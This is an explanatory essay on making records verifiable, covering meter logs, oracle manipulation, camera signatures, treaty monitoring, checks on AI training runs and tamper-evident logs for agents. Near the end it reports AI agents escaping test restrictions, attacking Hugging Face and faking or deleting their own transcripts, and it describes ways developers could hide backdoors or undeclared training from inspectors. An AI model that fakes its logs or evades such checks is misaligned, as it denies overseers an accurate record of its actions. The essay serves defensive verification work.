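Suppose the file for 14 March fails the check. The parties can't dispute the failure, but they can argue about its cause. The facility explains that in June it moved its records to a new database, which saved every file with different line endings but changed no readings. This is plausible, and the supplier's notes confirm it. All the other files from before June fail too, and the facility asks whether the verifier really wants to end the agreement over invisible characters. But a dishonest facility could have converted the files precisely to hide one falsified file among many harmless failures.

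The verifier can check the facility's explanation. If only the format changed, the facility can reverse the conversion, and the restored files will have the original digests. The verifier can also search for the original file. Each of the 24 readings has 2,000 other possible values, so 48,000 files differ from the present one in a single reading. Trying each in a hundred possible formats means computing 4.8 million digests, which takes a laptop a few seconds. If the matching file has 412 where the present one has 312, the reading changed, whether or not the database also changed the format. This search works because the file is short and predictable, and it couldn't recover a video that a website had recompressed.

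Wheeler ran into the same difficulty with compilers. Two binaries may differ only because each contains its creation time, but he considers it extremely difficult to show that a difference is harmless when an adversary may have caused it. He therefore advises making the results identical first. He also warns that a malfunctioning attack can look like a mysterious compiler defect, so programmers who work around the defect leave the attack in place.

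The agreement can settle the response before either side has a particular mismatch to explain. For example:

- A file that fails the check counts as missing, and each missing hour counts as 2,000 kilowatt-hours, the most the line can carry.
- The facility has 30 days to produce a file that passes. No other explanation changes the count.
- Before it converts any files, the facility must show that the old ones still pass and send digests of the new ones, and it must keep the old ones.

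Under these rules, the facility gains nothing by giving a convincing explanation. Chrome's engineers were similarly strict about the flipped bit in the Yeti 2022 log, although they did not suspect its operator.

Strict rules can punish an honest facility for a failed disk. But if the agreement allows three days of lost records a year, a dishonest facility can use them to hide its three worst days. The parties should therefore base the allowance on how much harm the facility could do in that time as well as how often disks fail. They also need skill to draft the rules, because a clever negotiator can leave a loophole. The rules must bind the verifier's superiors too, or the facility will appeal to whoever can waive them.

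### Reading a billion entries

A short proof can show that a log is intact, but somebody still has to find out what it contains. Reading a billion entries at one per second, eight hours a day, would take a person 95 years. The twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1 were in public logs for months before anyone reported them.

Random sampling makes the task manageable if false entries are common enough. If a fraction *f* of the entries are false, the chance that *n* random draws miss all of them is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find at least one with 95 per cent probability, the verifier needs

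*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *f*).

For *f* = 0.1 per cent, that is 2,995 entries. At a minute each, a person can read them in about 50 hours.

| False entries in a log of a billion | Share | Draws for 95% probability | Draws for 99% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 | 0.0000001% | 950 million | 990 million |

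The 2,995 draws would be enough for a log of any length with the same share of false entries. But sampling is very unlikely to catch a forger who needs to change only one entry.

The facility has to sign the log head before it can know which entries the verifier will draw. An entry it refuses to open has to count as false. The two sides can derive the draw from a randomness beacon's next value, so neither can rig it. The verifier must also be able to recognise a false entry. A reading of 312 looks as ordinary as 412, so the verifier needs something to compare it with, such as the grid company's figures. If the verifier recognises only half of the false entries, the sample has to grow to 5,990. If the forged entries pass every comparison, no sample, however large, will expose them.

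A fixed query can find a single entry among a billion. A program can add up all the readings and compare the total with the cap, or list every hour above 1,900 kilowatt-hours, and anyone who runs it on the same log gets the same answer. But a query finds only what its author thought to look for, as Cloudflare learned from its alerts, and a facility that knows the threshold can stay just below it. To keep the threshold secret, the verifier can send the facility a commitment to the query before the year starts and open it at the end. The facility then doesn't know what level to stay below, and the commitment prevents the verifier from choosing a threshold afterwards to get the result they want.

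An AI system could read every entry and look for patterns that nobody thought to specify, but the verifier would then depend on a more capable judge, which a fixed check was supposed to make unnecessary. The AI system might miss something, a forger might write entries to mislead it, or its developer might have an interest in the result.

The verifier can limit this dependence by treating the AI system as SymCrypt's reviewers treated the agents that wrote their proofs. The system should list suspicious entries by number, with its reasons, so that the verifier can check them against the log head and other evidence. This makes it easy to catch false accusations, but not omissions. To estimate how much the system misses, the verifier can add known false entries to a private copy of the log and count how many it finds. The verifier can also read 2,995 random entries from those the system passed.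 If none is wrong, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in a thousand of the passed entries contains an error that a person would recognise. Neither test covers a forgery good enough to deceive both the AI system and the verifier.

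## Where data enter the record: sensors and the oracle problem

Suppose the facility has run a cable that bypasses its meter. In the hour ending at 3 a.m. on 14 March, 412 kilowatt-hours enter the building, but only 312 pass through the meter. The facility logs the meter's reading of 312, and independent witnesses countersign the log head. The verifier's software is sound and every check succeeds, because nobody has altered anything since the meter took its reading.

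The log now protects the false figure as well as it would protect a true one. If an engineer finds the cable in June, replacing 312 with 412 will make the check fail. The engineer can only add a new entry that contradicts the old one, and no proof will show a later reader which is correct.

### What a ledger can check

Programmers of shared ledgers call this the oracle problem. An oracle here is any mechanism that brings outside data into a ledger, and is unrelated to the random oracle model of commitment schemes. Oracles matter because some ledgers, such as Ethereum's, hold smart contracts, which are programs that move money automatically when certain conditions are met. The facility could deposit $1 million in such a program, which would pay the grid company if the year's readings totaled more than the cap.

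Anyone with a copy of the ledger can add up the 8,760 readings and confirm that the program paid correctly. They can also check whether someone has already spent a coin, because that depends only on what the ledger contains. But a reading enters the ledger as a message from outside. The ledger's rules can check who signed the message, when it arrived, whether the figure is between 0 and 2,000, and whether it agrees with other messages.

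On two nights the ledger received "312", but 312 kilowatt-hours flowed on one and 412 on the other. The ledger's contents are the same in both cases, so any rule that depends only on those contents must accept both messages or reject both.

### One source, many reporters or a vote

Designers can still choose whose messages the ledger accepts, and can make false ones expensive. They mostly use three designs:

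| Design | What the verifier has to assume | Likely attack |
|---|---|---|
| One named source signs each value | The source is honest and competent, and keeps its key safe | Bribe the source or deceive its instrument |
| The ledger takes the median of many reports | More than half the reporters are honest and observe separately | Deceive whatever most of them observe |
| Token holders vote if somebody disputes a result | Voters would lose more by lying than they could win | Collect enough votes while betting on the outcome |

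The median is the middle report when they are sorted by size. Suppose five parties report the consumption for 3 a.m. Four give 409, 411, 412 and 415, and a corrupt one gives 0. The mean drops to 329, but the median is 411. In general, if 2*f* + 1 parties report and at most *f* of them lie, the median is always within the range of the honest reports. At least *f* + 1 reports are at or below the median and at least *f* + 1 are at or above it, so each group includes at least one honest report. But if all five parties copy the bypassed meter's reading of 312, the median is 312 even though none of them has lied.

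Votes are meant for questions that no instrument measures. Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, relies on a voting system called UMA. According to Cryptonewz (2025), anyone can propose a result by putting up a bond of $750, and anyone else can challenge it. If the dispute continues, holders of UMA's token vote. Voters earn rewards for siding with the majority, so each has a reason to pick the answer they expect to win. When the truth is obvious, that answer is probably the true one. But a voter who sees one very large holder backing the wrong answer may earn more by voting the same way.

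In March 2025 people had bet about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with President Trump before April. The odds of "yes" rose from 9 to 100 per cent between 24 and 25 March, although there was no official agreement. Somebody challenged the result, but a large token holder cast a substantial number of "yes" votes and it stood (Web3 Is Going Just Great, *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*). A "yes" share bought at 9 cents paid a dollar. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations, but refused refunds. The two governments signed a deal on 30 April, a month after the bet's deadline.

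Many users suspected manipulation, though a large holder might instead have read the question differently. Either way, nobody had to tamper with the ledger, and anyone can recount the votes and confirm that the payments followed from them.

A vote like this is safe only while controlling it costs more than the bets could pay. An attacker can sell the tokens afterwards, so the attack costs only the value they lose in the scandal. Nothing stops the bets from growing much faster than the tokens' value. Voters can also face a question with no clear answer. In December 2025 a market worth more than $59 million depended on whether Polymarket would launch its American platform that year. The company had opened it to a small group of testers, and traders disagreed about whether that counted as a launch, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025).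 More reporters would not have settled the dispute, since everyone agreed on what had happened.

### An accurate price in a manipulated market

The Mango Markets case involved no false report. Mango Markets was a trading platform that ran as a set of programs on a ledger and let customers borrow against the value of their holdings. To value these, it used an oracle that averaged prices from three other exchanges, as Willkie's *CFTC Alleges Manipulative Trading* (2023), a law firm's summary, explains. The CFTC (2023), which regulates US commodity trading, accused a trader named Avraham Eisenberg of taking more than $110 million from the platform on 11 October 2022. The alleged scheme had five steps:

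1. Eisenberg opened two anonymous accounts and put $5 million in each.
2. One account sold the other a large number of contracts that would gain value if Mango's own token, MNGO, became more expensive.
3. He bought MNGO heavily on the exchanges that the oracle used. Its price rose more than 13-fold in 30 minutes, according to FinanceFeeds' *CFTC sues game theorist Avraham Eisenberg for $110m worth “oracle manipulation” on Mango Markets*.
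4. The oracle passed on the new price, and the second account showed an enormous profit.
5. He borrowed other digital currencies against that profit and withdrew them, with no intention of repaying.

Avi Eisenberg's first account lost as much as his second gained, but he could abandon the first. Blockworks' *Avi Eisenberg Faces More Charges* reports his defence that his team had used the protocol "as designed". A jury convicted him in April 2024, but a judge overturned the verdict in May 2025, partly because prosecutors had not shown that he told the platform anything false.

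The oracle gave the prices at which people were trading, so better signatures or more honest reporters would not have stopped him. The median of the three exchanges would have failed too, since he was buying on all of them. A daily average would have worked better. Even if MNGO had stayed at 13 times its old price for the full 30 minutes, its 24-hour average would have risen by only 25 per cent. But a daily average also makes a lender slow to react when a price really collapses.

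### A warm evening in Paris

In April 2026 something similar seems to have happened to a thermometer. Polymarket settled its bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris using one weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. On the evening of 6 April, after an afternoon at about 18°C, the reading jumped to 22°C and a user won $14,000. On 15 April it reached 22°C again and a user won $20,000. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reports that weather enthusiasts suspected a battery-powered hairdryer, but that nobody had confirmed the cause. The French weather agency, Météo-France, complained to the airport police of tampering. According to DL News, it cited physical findings on one of its instruments as well as the data.

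If somebody did use a hairdryer, the thermometer correctly measured the air around it, and the error was treating that air as the weather in Paris. Other measurements support the hairdryer explanation. The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets* reports that on 15 April the temperature rose from 16.9 to 21.9°C in 12 minutes while the humidity plunged. Warming air by that much without adding water lowers its relative humidity by about a quarter, whereas changing only the temperature figures in a database would have left the humidity figures as they were. A real change in the weather is also unlikely, because no neighbouring station recorded one, according to Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026), a Greek newspaper report.

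People noticed the spikes because they had reasons to study the station's data. One of them, the meteorologist Ruben Hallali, runs a firm that certifies insurance policies that pay out according to measured weather. No automatic check prevented the payouts, and Polymarket did not reverse them. On 19 April it switched to the thermometer at another airport, Le Bourget.

Settling the bets on the median of five stations around Paris would have kept both spikes from affecting the result. A forger would then have needed heaters at three stations, though someone might still do that for a reported $34,000. The legal risk is probably the greater deterrent, since the maximum penalty for such tampering is seven years in prison and a €300,000 fine, according to Ta Nea. *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity* (Mamudi, 2026) reports that the French gambling regulator ordered internet providers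 to block Polymarket in July.

*Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co. on Markets* (Gil, 2026) reports that Kalshi, a competing market, chose The Weather Company in August as the single source of data for settling some of its weather bets. The company will also show Kalshi's odds in its app. Bettors have to trust that the company's instruments are harder to reach than the one in Paris, and that its interest in the partnership does not affect its data.

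### Signing at the sensor

If the facility's staff copy readings from the meter into a database, they can change a figure before anyone makes the record tamper-evident. A meter that signs its own readings prevents this. *CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) describes a design from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, for door switches, motion detectors and cameras that monitor stored items. Each device signs its data and adds a counter that increases with every message, so missing or repeated messages can be detected. The enclosure destroys the private key if it detects tampering, so an intruder who opens the device can't use it to sign false data. These measures wouldn't reveal the spare cable, which runs outside the enclosure.

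Some cameras now sign pictures in a format called C2PA, after the industry group that wrote it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. In outline, it works like this:

1. The camera holds a private key, and a certificate vouches that the matching public key belongs to a genuine camera.
2. When the photographer takes a picture, the camera turns the light readings into an image file and computes its digest.
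3. The camera signs a short statement that contains the digest and details such as the time and the model.
4. It attaches the statement, the signature and the certificate to the image.
5. A viewer's software recomputes the digest, checks the signature, traces the certificate to an authority it accepts and looks up whether anyone has revoked it.

An editing program can add its own signed statement about what it changed. A valid signature links the file to a camera's key, but the viewer has to assume that the camera signs only images it has just captured through its own lens.

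That assumption failed for the Nikon Z6III, which gained C2PA signing in a software update on 27 August 2025. A week later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that an owner, Adam Horshack, had made the camera sign a picture it should have rejected. The camera can lay a new exposure over an older picture from the memory card. Z System User's *Content Inauthentication* explains that the camera did not check whether the older picture was authentic. A forger could load any suitable file, add an exposure that contributed nothing and receive a signed image.

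Horshack first photographed a screenshot with a second Z6III, without signing. He then wrote a program that converts any digital image into Nikon's raw format, and his camera signed an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. The signed image was an exact digital copy of the generated one, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025).

Nikon suspended the service on 5 September, which stopped owners from installing new certificates, but cameras that already had one could still sign images. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon then announced it would revoke every certificate it had issued. Revocation helps only if the viewer's software checks for it, and heise online's *Photo news* found that some checking sites still accepted the false images.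 Revocation also deprives honest photographers of their evidence. A trusted timestamp would not restore the evidential value of a genuine picture from 1 September, because the flaw had existed since the feature was introduced and the camera could already have signed anything by then.

A manufacturer can fix a fault like Nikon's, but even a camera without faults will sign a photograph of a screen. A forger can display a generated image on a good monitor and photograph it so that it fills the frame. The signature will pass every check, because the light entered the lens at the stated time and nobody altered the file. Some Sony cameras also sign distance measurements, so a screen shows up as flat. The forger then needs a physical model with some depth, or a way to fool the distance sensor.

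### Seismic stations on foreign soil

A photographer chooses what to put in front of the lens, and a state that hosts a monitoring station has similar control over the ground around it. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, worked on such stations for years. To check that a country was not testing nuclear weapons underground, other countries wanted seismometers inside its territory. Simmons called the country with the station the host and the country that relied on its data the monitor, and he assumed that each would cheat if it could. Their interests seem impossible to reconcile:

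- The host must be able to read everything the station sends, because the monitor could otherwise use it for spying.
- The monitor must know that the host has not altered, replaced or replayed the data.
- Neither may be able to forge a record. A monitor that could invent an explosion could accuse the host falsely, and the host could dismiss a genuine record as an invention.

If the monitor seals a secret key inside the station and the station uses it to compute a code for each reading, the host can read the data but can't change them unnoticed. That meets the first two requirements. But the monitor also has the key and could compute valid codes for made-up readings, so the codes would not convince an outside arbiter.

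Simmons (1988), in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, solves this by joining two or more authentication channels, so that each party has to trust only the part it supplied. With modern signatures, such a station could contain one signing unit from each side:

1. The monitor's unit signs each reading with a key that only the monitor knows.
2. The host's unit signs the reading together with the monitor's signature, using a key that only the host knows.
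3. The station sends everything unencrypted, and a record counts only if both signatures are valid.

Neither side can forge a record, because each lacks the other's key. But if the host regrets a genuine record, it can publish its own key so that anyone could have made its signature. The monitor still knows that its own unit signed the reading, but an arbiter can't be sure, because the monitor could now have produced both signatures. An arbiter who had installed a third unit would not need to trust anyone else. In Simmons's scheme, only all the parties together can make an undetected forgery.

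A signature can also carry a secret message, which violates the requirement that the host can read everything. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) describes a system the United States considered in 1978 that would have let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Soviet experts had to be able to verify the signatures, and the Americans had to be unable to forge them.

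Many signature schemes use a fresh random value each time, so one message has many valid signatures. A device in a silo could try about a thousand random values until the last ten bits of the signature matched the silo's number. The signature would still pass every check, and ten bits are enough to distinguish 1,024 silos. The host can prevent this by requiring a scheme that allows only one valid signature per message and key.

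*Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* describes the Red Box, a later arms-control device that lets the host see the data before the monitor does. The device checks that readings come from authentic equipment, signs them and passes them to the host, which can redact them before forwarding them to the monitor. The monitor can still confirm that what it receives is authentic.

### Physical signals arrive unsigned

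Simmons starts by assuming that the only ways to deceive are to forge, change or resend the data. But the host can also manipulate the seismometer or the explosion, and no combination of keys prevents that. Ground waves, light and electric current come from sources that hold no private key, so the sensor has no signature to check. Data can be signed only once a device has turned the signal into numbers, and anyone who controls what reaches that device controls what it signs.

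Some signals can carry a signature because a key holder produces them, unlike the signals from a nuclear explosion. Europe's Galileo navigation satellites, for example, broadcast signed data, so a receiver can reject a fabricated message. A forger can still record the genuine signal and replay it with a short delay, which shifts the position that a simple receiver calculates.

The International Monitoring System, the worldwide sensor network for the treaty banning nuclear tests, relies on more than authentication. Each station must authenticate its data before it can be certified, according to *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations*. Sandia National Laboratories (2014) describes two layers of protection. The first consists of signatures, locked vaults and switches that report when somebody opens a vault. The second looks for sudden changes in a station's background noise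 and compares its signals with those from the rest of the network.

The comparison is difficult to defeat because about four earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more occur worldwide each day, and sensitive stations record many of them from thousands of kilometres away. If the host moves the seismometer to a quiet vault, or feeds it last month's vibrations while carrying out a test, the station will miss an earthquake that the others record. To hide this, the host would have to calculate what the earthquake should look like at that site and produce those vibrations within seconds of its real arrival. A host with a better model of the local rock could make a better imitation.

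The monitor also has to be sure that the host has not replaced the station's electronics. Berkeley Lab's *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Arms Control Monitoring and Safeguards Projects* lists research on differential fuzz testing, in which inspectors give a trusted device and the installed one the same large set of unusual inputs and compare the responses. A device modified to react to a particular secret input could still pass if the inspectors never try that input.

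### What staging an event costs

The host can weaken the signal instead of deceiving the station. Exploding a bomb inside a large underground cavity can make the seismic waves up to about 70 times smaller. For a one-kiloton explosion in salt, the cavity would need to be about 50 metres across, so the host would have to remove some 140,000 tonnes of salt without the work being spotted by satellite. Nearby instruments might still detect the waves. *Seismology and CTBT Verification* notes that hundreds of institutions run seismometers, and that networks with freely available data cover large parts of the world down to magnitude 3 or below. The explosion could also leak radioactive gas, which the treaty's air samplers can detect however weak the seismic waves are.

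A host hiding a test has to defeat each kind of measurement in a different way. Muffling the blast doesn't contain the gas, and sealing the cavity doesn't hide the excavated salt. A second seismometer beside the first would add much less, because the same trick could deceive both. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, said in 1988 that a monitoring network must be able to defeat any credible attempt to evade or deceive it. That standard doesn't cover attempts that would take more effort than a secret test is worth.

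The verifier of the electricity cap can apply the same reasoning to the spare cable. Almost all the electricity that most buildings use ends up as heat, which the facility has to remove. If the facility draws 412 kilowatts and cools itself with water that warms by 10 degrees, it needs about 10 litres of water a second. A meter reading of 312 kilowatts would correspond to only 7.5 litres a second. An inspector who can measure the water's flow and temperature to within 5 per cent will see the difference. To hide it, the facility would have to remove 100 kilowatts of heat by another route, perhaps a second set of pipes, which are more expensive and harder to hide than a cable.

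The verifier can also test the meter with a known load. Suppose the agreement lets an inspector switch on a 50-kilowatt heater inside the building at times a randomness beacon selects. If the spare cable carries about a quarter of the current, the meter will show an increase of only about 38 kilowatts. The facility could install a switch that disconnects the cable whenever the heater comes on, but the meter would then jump by about 150 kilowatts, which is just as suspicious. The test would miss a cable that supplies a separate hall and is not connected to the metered circuit.

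Unlike digests, physical measurements never match exactly, so the agreement also has to state how large a difference it will tolerate. For example, if the estimate from the cooling water exceeds the meter's monthly total by more than 8 per cent, the higher figure counts. As with an allowance for lost records, the facility can use up this margin, by hiding a little under 8 per cent of its consumption every month. A 2 per cent limit would let it hide less, but if the instruments are accurate only to 5 per cent, that limit would also penalise facilities that have hidden nothing.

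## Records kept by the party being checked

An inspector who measures the cooling water is comparing the facility's log with evidence the facility doesn't control. This is a better check if the facility committed to its log before seeing that evidence. If the grid company will publish its delivery figures in June, a facility that hasn't committed to anything can wait for them, then produce a log that matches them where they are precise and understates its consumption where they are vague. A facility that sent a digest of its log every midnight would have had to choose any false figures without knowing what the grid company would be able to show. Detectives take a suspect's statement before disclosing their evidence for the same reason.

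The digest prevents the facility from changing its account later, but it can't show that the log was true or complete. How much the digest helps depends on what evidence turns up afterwards and whether the facility could have foreseen it.

### A sealed list of weapons sites

This problem is acute in arms control. The United States has asked North Korea for a complete declaration of its nuclear sites, but North Korea has reason to fear that the declaration would become a list of targets if talks collapsed. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposes that North Korea commit to the whole list at the outset and reveal it one site at a time. The proposal extends a scheme for warhead inventories in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe,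 2017).

1. North Korea lays a grid over its map, with a point at every minute of latitude and longitude. That makes 151,200 points, and each has its own leaf in a Merkle tree.
2. In each leaf, North Korea commits either to a description of the site at that point or to there being no site. Outside estimates suggest 100 to 200 sites, so nearly all the leaves would say "nothing".
3. It publishes only the root, which its diplomats could carry to the talks on a piece of paper.
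4. When negotiations reach a site, North Korea opens that leaf. The first layer gives the location, type and status, and contains the digest of a second layer.
5. Shortly before inspectors arrive, it opens the second layer, which lists the warheads, missiles, plutonium and uranium at the site. The inspectors compare the list with what they find.

The first layer also contains a random number from the inspectors, which shows that North Korea wrote the entry after receiving the number. Because the coordinates determine the leaf, North Korea can't keep two answers for one place. If the United States suspects a tunnel somewhere, it names the coordinates and North Korea has to open that leaf. If the leaf describes a site, both sides wait for the scheduled inspection. If it contains "nothing", a special inspection follows.

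A state that wants to cheat has to decide how before it publishes the root. It could understate the warheads at some of its sites, but it would then have to remove the extra warheads before each inspection. It has agreed not to move anything between sites, and satellites may be watching. If 10 of 150 declared sites have false inventories and inspectors visit 20 at random, they have about a 77 per cent chance of visiting at least one of the ten.

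Leaving a site out altogether is safer for North Korea, because no inspection of declared sites would expose the omission. The false "nothing" matters only if a satellite image or a defector points to the right coordinates, and then North Korea can't claim that it had meant to declare the site later. Philippe and colleagues argue that this risk gives it a reason to declare everything from the start. That is plausible for a large plant but less so for a tunnel that holds a few warheads. Challenges also have a drawback for the United States, since each one reveals what its intelligence services suspect. And the two sides would have to limit the number of challenges, because enough questions about empty points would reveal the whole map.

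For agreements that last many years, Philippe and colleagues suggest repeating the declaration at intervals. Each signed declaration would include a digest of the previous one, so the state's accounts of where everything was would have to form a single history.

Others have since adapted the idea. *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes how a state could show, without any treaty partner, that it keeps to a limit on missiles. The state would commit to a protected list of its silos, let public random numbers select some that should be empty, and open those to satellites. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, give each warhead a "passport" and use zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing anything else, to show that the declared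 warheads comply with a treaty. They aim to avoid intrusive inspections, but the proofs do not cover a warhead that never received a passport.

### Snapshots of a model in training

Governments that wanted to limit the training of powerful AI models would face a similar difficulty, because the same chips can train a permitted model or a forbidden one. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that developers keep records of their training runs which inspectors could check afterwards. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.) Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps. Shavit's scheme records the weights along the way:

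1. At the start of a run, the developer commits to its training data and settings, and a chip logs the digest.
2. At random moments, software built into each chip pauses the work and computes a digest of the weights that the chip is holding.
3. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, containing the data in order, the settings, and copies of all the weights at intervals, called checkpoints.
4. Inspectors select chips at random and read their digests. For each one, the developer has to supply a transcript that leads to those weights.
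5. The verifier picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training between them, and checks that the result is close to the developer's.

The fifth step comes from *Proof-of-Learning*, a 2021 method by Hengrui Jia and colleagues for showing who trained a model. The result can only match approximately, because small hardware variations make even two honest repetitions diverge. The random timing in the second step stops the developer from loading innocent weights just before a snapshot. Because of the commitment in the first step, a false transcript has to lead to weights the developer could not have known when it committed. Shavit adds that verifiers can keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do, so the developer has to commit to a transcript without knowing how they will examine it.

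Neither side needs to reveal its secrets to the other. The developer first reports only digests, and later supplies the data and weights to a small group of computers that both sides trust and that have no outside connection.

Larger runs require fewer inspections. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips of a type common in 2023 and uses twice the computation that an agreement allows. Shavit estimates that, to have a 90 per cent chance of catching the violation within a month, inspectors would have to examine about 770 chips a year if the limit is 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and about 24,300 if the limit is the size of the run that produced GPT-3 in 2020. The scheme is therefore practical only for very large runs.

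Shavit left open how to recognise a false transcript. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) offered a partial answer in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They compute the random seed from the digests of all the data, because a cheat who controls the random initial weights and data order can steer training towards a chosen result. Changing one bit of the data changes the seed, and so the order. A developer who trains on one dataset and later claims another would have to explain checkpoints that don't fit the order the claimed dataset requires.

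Their second tool uses the fact that a model does slightly better on data it has just seen, an effect that fades. By testing 1 per cent of the data against each checkpoint, a verifier can tell whether the model trained on the declared data at the declared point. Together the two tests add about 1.3 per cent to the computing needed for the original run. In experiments on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, they detected fake checkpoints that the researchers had made by splicing two runs together or by interpolation.

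The memory test fails if the developer trains on everything it declared plus something extra, because the verifier can't test for data it doesn't know about. Choi and colleagues simulated this by adding 5 per cent of computer code to one of 18 segments. The weights changed unusually much in that segment, and repeating it confirmed the fraud. But a modest addition to a few segments might not produce such a spike. If only one segment is bad, a verifier who repeats 3 of the 18 at random has a 1 in 6 chance of picking it. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a developer might disguise large changes by reporting false settings, and that their tests can't detect small insertions such as backdoors, which make a model misbehave on a secret signal.

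Reinforcement learning is harder to check because the model generates much of its own training data by trying things and receiving scores, so a developer can't commit to that data in advance. Shavit writes that it is not obvious how to extend the commitment to such training, and Choi and colleagues state that their protocol does not apply to it. This is a serious gap, since developers have come to rely heavily on reinforcement learning since 2023.

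### Moving the recorder off the chip

Proposals from 2025 and 2026 keep much of this framework. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes the escrow of Philippe and colleagues among its tools, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats Shavit's suggestion of a neutral cluster. The second paper also rates training transcripts as needing further research and development, and cites an estimate that chips with strong physical protection could take several years.

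In Shavit's scheme, the developer owns the chips that keep the record and could tamper with them for months between inspections. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes that the verifier capture, hash and timestamp all the traffic that enters and leaves a data centre. If asked, the developer has to show that the work it declared accounts for that traffic. The proposal addresses only undeclared work, not whether the declared work obeys the rules.

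*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also describes network devices that log random samples of the data passing to and from the chips. The verifier can then rerun individual kernels, the small programs that run on a chip, instead of whole segments of training. Devices between a chip and its memory would have access to the most data but would be very difficult to install, while devices further from the chip are easier to install.

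Some researchers hope to replace sampling with cryptographic proofs that every step of a computation was correct. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that proving each training step still takes a lot of computation. It also lists as an open problem how to make different hardware produce bit-for-bit identical results, so that the computation in the proof is the one that actually ran. The same problem affects checks that rerun the computation, because if honest results vary, the verifier has to allow a margin of error that a cheat can use.

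### Logs that survive a break-in

In the examples so far, a government or company falsifies its own records. AI agents, which carry out long tasks by running commands and using other software, may also falsify records. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) describes the case that prompted it. During OpenAI's internal security tests in 2026, agents escaped their restrictions and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found attempts to fake, edit or delete parts of the transcripts, and a few successful demonstrations of faking tool calls.

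Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey had worked on a similar problem in the 1990s, when the worry was a human intruder who takes over a computer and edits its log. Their method, forward-secure logging, gives each entry its own secret key:

1. The computer and a trusted outsider share a first key.
2. For each new entry, the computer calculates a code from the entry and the current key. Nobody can produce the right code without that key.
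3. The computer hashes the key to get the next one, and erases the old one.

An intruder who arrives at entry 5,000 finds only the key for that entry. They can hash it to get all the later keys, but recovering an earlier one takes a preimage attack. The outsider has the first key, so they can recompute every code and detect any change to the first 4,999 entries. Entries from 5,000 onwards are worthless as evidence, since the intruder can write anything there with valid codes.

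The intruder can also delete entries. If entries 4,900 to 4,999 describe the break-in, removing them leaves a shorter log in which every code is correct. The keys for those entries no longer exist, so the intruder can't replace them, and the log has to stop at 4,899. That is suspicious only to someone who knows the log should have continued. The usual remedy is to send the number of entries, or a signed log head, to an outsider at regular intervals.

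Forward security doesn't help against the computer's owner, who can secretly keep the first key and rewrite the log from the beginning. The facility could do this with its meter log at any time. It can therefore protect an operator's log from the operator's agents, but a regulator who doubts the operator needs copies or digests that the operator can't reach.

### A flight recorder for agents

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner built a log for that second situation (*Agent Flight Recorder*, 2026). It sits between an agent and its tools and writes one entry for each action. Each entry records what the agent proposed, which safety rules the system applied, whether a person approved, what actually ran, and what changed. It also identifies the documents the agent had read, the software versions, and any other agent that requested the action. The log leaves out the model's reasoning, partly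 because reasoning varies between models and developers may forbid logging it.

Each entry includes the digest of the previous one, and every 100 entries form a Merkle tree. The recorder combines the root of each tree with the previous published value and puts the result on a public ledger. The entries stay private, and the operator can give an auditor the key to a single entry without exposing the others.

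Recording an action took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain log, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. About every hundredth entry took some 30 milliseconds, because the recorder had to sign a ledger transaction. At the prices Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed, publishing the roots for 100,000 actions would cost about $6,900 on Ethereum itself and $2.30 on a cheaper ledger that settles its transactions there. This overhead is small for an agent whose actions often take seconds, but most of the measurements come from simulated workloads, and the test on real agents covered only 38 actions.

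To test the protection, they made four kinds of change at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries:

| Change to the log | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | Chain, trees and public ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Present a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

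The hash chain missed one case in ten because no later entry contains the final entry's digest. The perfect scores in the fourth column apply only to a forger who changes an entry and leaves the later digests alone. A forger who controls the machine can rebuild every later digest and root, because anyone can compute SHA-256. This produces a second version of the log, which only the public ledger exposed.

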